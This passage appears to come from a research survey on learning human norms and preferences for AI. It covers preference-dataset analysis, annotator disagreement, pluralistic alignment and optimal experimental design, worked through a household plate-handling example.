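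2. Another language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers check each description on 300 new pairs and discard it if it doesn't match the feature.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the vote:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ response A has than response B, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\beta_j$ is the weight voters give feature $j$.

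The first two steps don't use votes, so a designer can check what a set of responses can measure before paying anyone to judge it. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as luxury versus budget travel.

Across seven datasets, the features captured about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. Preferences often reversed from one dataset to another. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavoured both. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, whereas complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. The only consistent preferences were for direct answers and structured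 formatting, which have little to do with morality.

Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes had scored 8.9% on the safety questions of a widely used test, where guessing gives 25%. Training on the changed votes raised the score to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other questions. The repair is useful, but the researchers supplied the standard for when to refuse, since the visitors had voted the other way. The votes don't show that visitors reject that standard, because people who ask for something forbidden tend to prefer the answer that provides it and might still object if a stranger got the same answer.

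### Differences between annotators

Community Alignment has enough judgments per person for WIMHF to estimate how much each feature's weight varies between annotators. The method assumes that a feature's weights follow a bell curve across annotators, so their average and spread imply what share of annotators have a preference opposite to the average.

| Feature | Average weight | Spread (standard deviation) | Share with the opposite preference |
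|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | About 18% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | About 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | About 10% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | About 39% |

Annotators varied least on features such as whether a response discussed food, but only because hardly anyone cared about them. The preference for direct suggestions is more likely to be shared, because its average strength is large compared with how much it varies between annotators.

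Using 16 of a person's conversations to learn an individual weight for paragraphs improved predictions of that person's other choices by only about 1%. Movva and colleagues chose this feature partly because adapting to it is harmless, whereas a model that adapted to each user's politics might create echo chambers.

### Users of one platform and people at large

The two datasets don't show whether LMArena's visitors and HH-RLHF's annotators have different values, because the prompts and responses also differ, and the HH-RLHF annotators who dealt with hostile prompts were following an assignment. To separate these causes, both groups would have to judge the same pairs and answer the same question.

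Agreement within one platform is just as hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues recruited their players through a programme for Xbox enthusiasts, and the players usually chose among four ways to continue a story. Always predicting the most popular option was right 36.4% of the time. The best method that used a player's earlier choices was right 37.7% of the time, so knowing those choices hardly helped. The players may have had similar tastes, or some options may have made better stories. Either way, the result describes the entertainment preferences of people who like games enough to join such a programme.

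### Differences that demographic groups miss

A common check for shared norms is to compare the answers of men and women, or of people in different countries. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* that this comparison can miss most of the disagreement. In their method, a language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short profile of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings.

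The researchers measure how much this reduces the prediction error compared with knowing nothing about the person. For example, if the earlier ratings themselves reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, the profile preserves 75% of the usable information. The best profiles preserved more than 70% on all four large datasets. (In one of the four, the "raters" were written values and duties and not people.)

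Demographic information generally helped little, except with American opinion surveys, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. Sorting people into two groups by their profiles preserved 60% of the usable information for DICES-990, a larger DICES set with raters in the US and India, and 51% for the opinion surveys. On the datasets with demographic information, these groupings predicted ratings better than the best single demographic category, without using more groups. The survey groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, while the DICES groups separated people who were sensitive to offensive language from those who were not. A four-group version for DICES spread every demographic category almost evenly across the groups.

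Two countries can have the same average rating even when people within each country disagree sharply. If half the raters in each country call 80% of conversations safe and the other half call 30% safe, both countries average 55%. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that people's choices in everyday scenarios were consistent across the demographic groups it recorded, but a similar split within every group would produce the same result. Its annotators also came mostly from the US and the UK.

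Different values can lead to the same ratings, so a profile is only a guess about why someone judged as they did.

### Judgments that hold across people

The best evidence of shared judgment concerns serious, concrete harm. In PluriHarms, raters gave higher harm ratings to requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime. Features of the request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. The rest could be individual opinion or momentary noise, and the two can't be separated because nobody rated the same request twice.

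Raters disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harm. Li and colleagues deliberately sampled such cases, taking 64% of their requests from the middle three of eleven levels. The data therefore show where people tend to disagree, but not how often they disagree about ordinary requests.

People may also rank items similarly but score them differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated how harmful prompts about disability were. Their typical ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. They seem to have agreed on which harms are worse but differed in how strictly they rated them, like the examiners of medical candidates. However, four people are too few to represent disabled people in general.

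Everyday customs vary much more, even within one country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five Indian regions 611 questions about daily life. They counted a region as having a consensus when at least four of its five participants gave the same answer. All five regions had a consensus on 132 questions, but their consensus answers matched on only 52. All the regions agreed on 23% of the questions about traffic and 2% of those about festivals.

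Five people per region is a small sample. If only a third of a region follows a custom, at least four of the five participants will name it about 5% of the time. The questions were also about what people do, such as which gift they bring to new parents, so even full agreement wouldn't show that anyone minds a different gift.

Differences between countries can also look larger than they are. Agarwal and colleagues found that a simple program correctly identified which of five countries a survey respondent came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the countries differ on some questions, but they may still agree on most. If people everywhere gave the same answers to 40 questions and each country had its own answer to one more, the program would always be right. To find what the countries share, a dataset designer has to compare them question by question.

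The survey can help with this because Agarwal and colleagues separated questions about what people ought to do from questions about how the world is or what respondents do themselves. They kept 41 of the 59 groups of questions. The synthetic pairs are weaker evidence because the models that wrote them were also given each respondent's demographic profile and may have added details based on stereotypes. The researchers checked for stereotyping by hand.

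### When the task changes

Agreement on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another. *DisaBench* also had people judge models' responses to the prompts, and they disagreed on 27% of the responses. Agreement beyond chance was 0.31 for the responses and 0.63 for the harmfulness of the prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two figures use different measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. People agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about responses that expressed pity.

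A preference found in one task may not hold in another. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on this data might still learn to penalise it when someone asks how to reduce their household's emissions.

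Neutral data might also carry a group's preferences over to unrelated subjects. To test this, researchers trained four copies of a small language model, each on about 600 preference pairs from a different country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico). The pairs came from PRISM conversations in which participants were not instructed to discuss values or controversies. The researchers then compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with public opinion in each country.

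If opinions had spread, each copy should have matched its own country best. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British copies matched their own countries about 0.02 better than the others, while the Mexican and Chilean copies matched theirs 0.02 and 0.03 worse. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, with the American copy using more colons and the British copy more question marks. But a program that used style to distinguish the two was right only 53% of the time.

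A larger model or more data might give a different result. For now, there is no good reason to expect everyday conversations to teach a model a group's standards on other subjects. A designer who wants to learn those standards should ask about them directly.

### A common core without averaging

Standards that nearly everyone shares are worth looking for because a system often has to act without knowing whom it is serving, and it can apply such standards without guessing. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that combining people's judgments can be useful when a system has to choose one action.

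They also show how badly an average can mislead. Suppose two equally large groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model correctly predicts that half of all choices in the population are for A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) criticises most earlier alignment research for assuming that everyone has the same preferences, and finds that current training methods make models worse at adapting to different people's judgments.

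A designer can look for a common core by requiring a judgment to hold in every group, rather than averaging across groups. Suppose a majority group makes up 95% of the population and a minority group makes up 5%. If 96% of the majority and 20% of the minority approve of some conduct, overall approval is 92%, which looks like a consensus. A rule that requires 80% approval in each group would exclude that conduct from the common core.

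This rule needs enough people in each group. A sample of 100 people per country, as in PLURAL, would include about five members of such a minority. The rule also depends on how the designer defines the groups. Grouping people by demographics may hide the disagreement, as with DICES. But if the designer groups people by their answers to the question at issue, everyone who rejects the norm ends up in one group, and a single dissenter is enough to rule the norm out. Grouping people by their answers to other questions avoids this and can still reveal disagreements that cut across age, sex and country.

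## Choosing what to collect with a limited budget

A study of the plate norm with four tasks, three kitchen layouts and six people has 72 possible combinations, not counting repeat sessions. If the budget covers only 24 sessions, the designer has to decide which combinations to leave out.

An observation is more informative the more it reduces uncertainty in directions where the reward is still uncertain, where a direction is any way the weights could change together. In the earlier example, where a response scored $a$ points for being correct and $b$ points for being polite, comparing polite, correct answers with blunt, wrong ones narrowed only the sum $a+b$. After a thousand such comparisons, another adds almost nothing, while a single comparison between a blunt, correct answer and a polite, wrong one adds a lot because it narrows the difference $a-b$.

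### Measuring information

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that turns this idea into a calculation. Let $z_i$ be the list of differences between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the annotator chooses the first. If the score is a weighted sum of features, a D-optimal design is the affordable set $C$ of comparisons that achieves

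$$\max_{C}\;\det\Big(\sum_{i\in C} p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^{\top}\Big)$$

The matrix in the large brackets is the Fisher information. With enough data, the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the best estimate, and the larger the matrix's determinant, the smaller the ellipsoid.

Suppose the designer can afford ten comparisons and, knowing nothing yet, assumes that each could go either way.

| Comparisons | Determinant | Standard error of $a$ |
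|---|---|---|
| Ten of polite and correct against blunt and wrong | 0 | Unlimited |
| Nine of those, and one of blunt and correct against polite and wrong | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| Five of each | 6.25 | 0.63 |

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ gives the most weight to comparisons on which people are evenly split. A comparison on which 98% of people agree carries less than a tenth of the information of an evenly split one with the same features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken such lopsided comparisons to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

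The formula uses $p_i$, which depends on the weights the designer is trying to find, so designers often collect data in rounds and update their estimate after each one. D-optimality shrinks the whole ellipsoid, so someone who only needs the weight of one norm may do better to minimise the standard error of that weight.

### Choosing the dynamics

The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that can ask an expert for demonstrations in any of several settings with different dynamics. They measure how informative a setting is by how much the best behaviour there would change if the reward changed. With the ordinary hallway lamp, the flatmate does the same thing whether they want darkness or are following a rule about the switch, so demonstrations in that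 setting can't distinguish the two.

The method starts with a warm-up in which the learner rotates through the settings, because it can't yet estimate how informative each one is. The learner then always picks the setting with the largest information gain, meaning the one that adds the most information in directions where the learner has little so far.

Suppose nine flats have ordinary lamps and one has the faulty lamp. A learner that visits the flats in rotation spends 10 of 100 evenings with the faulty lamp. For a flatmate who wants darkness, a D-optimal design would assign 50 evenings to the faulty lamp, because the two kinds of lamp are mirror images and each provides information the other can't.

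Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, an agent trained on the learned reward will fall short of the best possible result in any setting, listed or not, by roughly at most

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m} \;+\; g_\perp B^2$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of directions that at least one listed setting reveals, and $d_\star$ is a similar number that also allows for noise in the demonstrations. The number of settings on the list doesn't appear, though a longer list does require a longer warm-up. With rotation, the guarantee can get worse in proportion to the length of the list, since the learner keeps returning to settings that have nothing left to reveal.

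The term $g_\perp B^2$ doesn't shrink with more data. $B$ limits the size of the reward's weights, and $g_\perp$ measures how much the best behaviour in the new setting depends on directions that no listed setting reveals. If the landlord controls the heating in every flat on the list, no choice among those flats will show what the tenants would pay for warmth. The designer can reduce this term only by adding different settings to the list.

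In one test, a simulated walker moved through mazes with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. The learner could choose among 100 mazes with randomly placed walls. It did as well after 20 demonstrations when it chose by information gain from the start as it did after 100 with rotation. The version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one. The proof requires the warm-up, but the experiment suggests a designer can keep the warm-up short.

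The learner often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. If the rest of the floor was open, the walker wandered at random, which showed that no square it could reach was better than another. This inference relies on the model of noisy choice, which people may not follow. For example, a person asked to make toast in a kitchen without bread may leave instead of acting at random.

### Choosing where the current estimate would do worst

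*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) describes a learner that chooses settings by expected loss instead of information. The learner assigns a probability to each reward function that fits the data. For each available setting, it finds the behaviour that does best on average across these functions, then calculates the expected loss from using that behaviour instead of the best one for the true reward. It selects the setting with the largest expected loss for the next demonstration.

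One example is a maze with three goals and some strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. A learner that could move the walls located all three goals and most of the lava after seeing two walks in each of three mazes.

An unsolvable maze can still yield information if the walker has plenty of open floor. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that unsolvable mazes yield none, which is true if the walker is shut in a tiny corner. Their method would be unlikely to choose either maze, because no behaviour can gain anything there, so a learner can't do much worse than the best one. Choosing settings by how much a learner could lose saves effort on details that never affect the best behaviour, but it also means that the method ignores a norm if no available setting makes it matter.

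The designed settings beat randomly chosen ones in some tests but not others. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's, the designed settings scored 71 in new continuous mazes, against 53 for randomly chosen ones. For a simulated swimming robot, the scores were 69 and 53. For two other robots, the randomly chosen settings scored slightly higher (56 against 52, and 40 against 35), but the differences were within the margin of error.

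Villin and colleagues compared both methods in small random worlds. The learner saw 100 demonstrations in up to ten settings, and the researchers tested the learned reward in 1,000 new settings. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| How the learner chose settings | All ten settings differ about equally | Some are near-duplicates, others very different |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
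| Information gain after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Largest expected loss | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One setting throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |

When the settings differed about equally, using several of them helped the learner a great deal, but how it chose them hardly mattered. Careful choice helped more when the list was uneven, which seems likely for a list of real kitchens. The demonstrators in these tests were programs that followed the assumed model exactly, and the worlds were tiny.

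### Choosing comparisons for language models

Research on choosing preference questions has mostly aimed at prediction, and the best questions for prediction can be poor for identification. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim for a reward model that picks the right response in every pair. Suppose the score difference lies between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.2 and 0.4 for another. A design that reduces the largest uncertainty would ask about the first pair. Zhao and Jun ask about the second, because the first pair's range already shows which response scores higher.

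But if the two responses in the wide-range pair differ only in honesty, the gap between them is the weight of honesty. Honesty might outweigh kindness in a job reference if that weight is 5 but not if it is 1, so someone trying to identify the norm should keep asking about that pair.

Shen and colleagues come closer to identification. They apply D-optimality to the last layer of a reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum. Of the eight selection methods compared, theirs were the most accurate and stable across three language models. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved all eight. However, another reward model supplied the labels, so they were like the labels of a single annotator with consistent preferences.

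The pairs that are most useful for training a language model may be the least informative about people's values. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selected pairs in which one response was probably much better than the other. Training on these pairs raised a model's average score on four tests by 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.05 for random pairs and 0.02 for pairs with the most uncertain outcomes. It also matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the data. A clear winner gives the model a good example to imitate, but its predictable result adds little to what the designer knows about people's values.

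Other results suggest that selection often isn't worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no consistent gain from one active method when models learned from comparisons of their own responses, although each round took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some training runs of one small model from going badly wrong. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of the active methods did better than its random counterpart on real crowdworkers' labels.

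These studies measured how well a model performs but did not test whether it had recovered a particular weight. Random selection is a poor way to find rare combinations. If 1% of the available pairs set honesty against kindness, 1,000 random pairs will include only about ten of them.

### Choosing annotators

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) uses D-optimality to choose both the question and the annotator. In its model, everyone has the same reward function, but people differ in how reliably they follow it, and the same person may be more reliable on law than on music. Reliability multiplies the difference in reward between the two answers in the Bradley–Terry formula.

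The most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. Suppose two replies differ by 2 points. An annotator with a reliability of 3 chooses the better one 99.8% of the time, so their answers show which reply is better but little about how much better it is. An annotator with a reliability of 1 chooses it 88% of the time, and each of their answers carries almost five times as much information about the size of the gap.

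Assuming one shared reward is a serious problem when looking for norms. If a few annotators reject a norm, a model with this assumption can only treat them as unreliable, and the design may then stop selecting them. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) recommends choosing annotators in a separate step, where the designer may deliberately pick someone who represents a minority. This seems the better approach for norms, since the designer wants to know who disagrees.

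### A plan for the kitchen

In all four tasks (making toast, washing up, clearing the table and serving guests), people have to move a stack of plates across the room. Carrying all the plates at once saves 30 seconds over making two trips. The three layouts change what else happens:

- On a hard floor (H), a dropped plate breaks. The norm is costly here, because following it means giving up the 30 seconds.
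- On a soft floor (S), dropped plates survive. Making two trips is still costly, but only a norm about careful handling would require it, not one about broken plates.
- With a trolley (T), people can move the whole stack safely in one trip. The norm costs nothing, so this layout shows whether they want to save time at all.

Each session includes stacks of several heights, each with a known risk of falling. The learner uses a person's choices on the hard floor to estimate how many minutes a broken plate is worth to that person.

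In a plan where each person has one task, persons 1 and 2 make toast, 3 and 4 wash up, 5 clears the table and 6 serves guests. Each person does one session in each layout and repeats the one on the hard floor, for a total of 24 sessions. As with the two annotators who rated different tasks, the data can't separate the effects of people from those of tasks. Three differences between tasks remain undetermined, so the determinant for a model with person and task effects is zero, however often people repeat their sessions.

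The partly crossed plan also has 24 sessions:

| | Toast | Washing up | Clearing | Serving guests (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | H, S | H, H again | – | – |
| Person 2 | – | H, S | H | H |
| Person 3 | H, H again | – | H, S | – |
| Person 4 | H | H, T | – | H |
| Person 5 | – | H | H, H again, T | – |
| Person 6 | H, T | – | H | H |

Every H marks a session in which following the norm requires a sacrifice, and "again" marks a repeat some weeks later. Each pair of training tasks has two people in common, which links all the people and tasks. If person and task effects are additive, the twelve first sessions on the hard floor are enough to estimate every difference between training tasks, with a standard error of about 0.8 times that of a single session. These sessions give 12 measurements for 8 unknowns, so the designer can also check whether the effects are additive.

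The price is half as many repeats, soft floors and trolleys as in the other plan. Each omission leaves something open:

- Nobody does all three training tasks. If person 2 is careless only when making toast, the data won't show it.
- The three soft-floor sessions involve different people and different tasks. If person 1 relaxes on the soft floor and person 3 doesn't, the cause could be the person or the task.
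- Persons 1 to 3 never use the trolley. The designer has to assume that they want to save time as much as the others do.
- Only three people repeat a session, so the designer has to assume that the other three are about equally consistent.
- All six people share one kitchen. The plan can't show whether a seventh person, or another household, has the same norm.

Six people are too few to support claims about people in general. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that, for the DICES conversations, the best number of raters by one measure rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

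The designer can use the twelve first sessions on the hard floor to decide how to set up the rest of the 24. If everyone makes two trips every time, the data give only a lower limit on the penalty, so making the second trip longer in later sessions would be better than repeating the same setup. If the schedule can't change, a version of Villin and colleagues' method picks all the settings beforehand, initially assuming that people are indifferent to everything.

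### Testing the norm on a new task

The designer keeps the serving sessions out of the analysis until the learner has made its predictions. Suppose that in the training tasks, persons 2, 4 and 6 treat a broken plate as being as bad as losing 11, 9 and 13 minutes, and that repeated sessions typically differ by about 2 minutes. If one norm governs all four tasks, the sessions where people serve guests should give similar figures. Figures of 10, 10 and 12 would support the claim, while 2, 1 and 3 would count against it.

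Low figures could still mean either that people care less about plates when they have guests or that each minute is worth more to them while the guests are waiting. The plan can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't separately measure how much time is worth during serving. The test also has to take place on the hard floor, because with a trolley, a learner that hadn't learned the norm would predict people's behaviour just as well as one that had.

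The designer can use serving as a test only once. If they adjust the learner after seeing the serving sessions, serving becomes a training task, and they need a fifth task for the next test.

A shared habit of prudence would also pass this test, so the plan needs evidence of what people expect of one another. Judgments use much less of the budget than sessions, so the designer could film one careful and one risky carry for each task and ask all six people whether they would object to each. This takes only 48 answers and covers every person's view of both carries for every task.

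### Where such designs go wrong

An optimal design is optimal only under the assumed model. Suppose the designer assumes that people's caution rises linearly with the height of the stack, from one plate to ten. The D-optimal plan then uses only stacks of one and ten. If people give up no time for one plate and 90 seconds for ten, the line predicts 50 seconds for six plates. But people may not worry at all until the stack is higher than six, and no number of sessions with one or ten plates would show this.

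Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model causes errors both in choosing the data and in fitting them. The most informative situations may also be unlike the ones in which people will use the system. The paper proposes a criterion that also favours data resembling the situations of use, and data likely to push the estimate in the opposite direction from the model's own error. In their experiments, this criterion did better than choosing by information alone. In the kitchen example, a designer could include some stacks of ordinary height.

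Staging a situation can also change how people behave in it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people decided whether to accept proposed splits of small sums of money. Across five experiments, they changed their behaviour to instil routines they wanted an AI to have. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe the AI values this.

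People who know that a robot is learning from them may also handle plates more gently than usual, which would make the estimated penalty too high. The comparison between floors still works if they take the same extra care in every layout, but it fails if they do so only when a plate could break. With the household's consent, the designer could record some ordinary evenings and check whether people take the same risks as in the demonstrations.

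Finally, a learner that requests labels only where it is uncertain can miss its confident errors. A learner trained on the two message-board archives may predict with high confidence that readers approve of formal posts. It will then request labels for borderline cases and never for the formal posts that readers would reject. The designer can guard against this by choosing part of the sample at random. If the learner is confidently wrong about 10% of cases, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. At 1%, the chance falls to 18%, so for rare but serious violations the designer has to write the cases deliberately.
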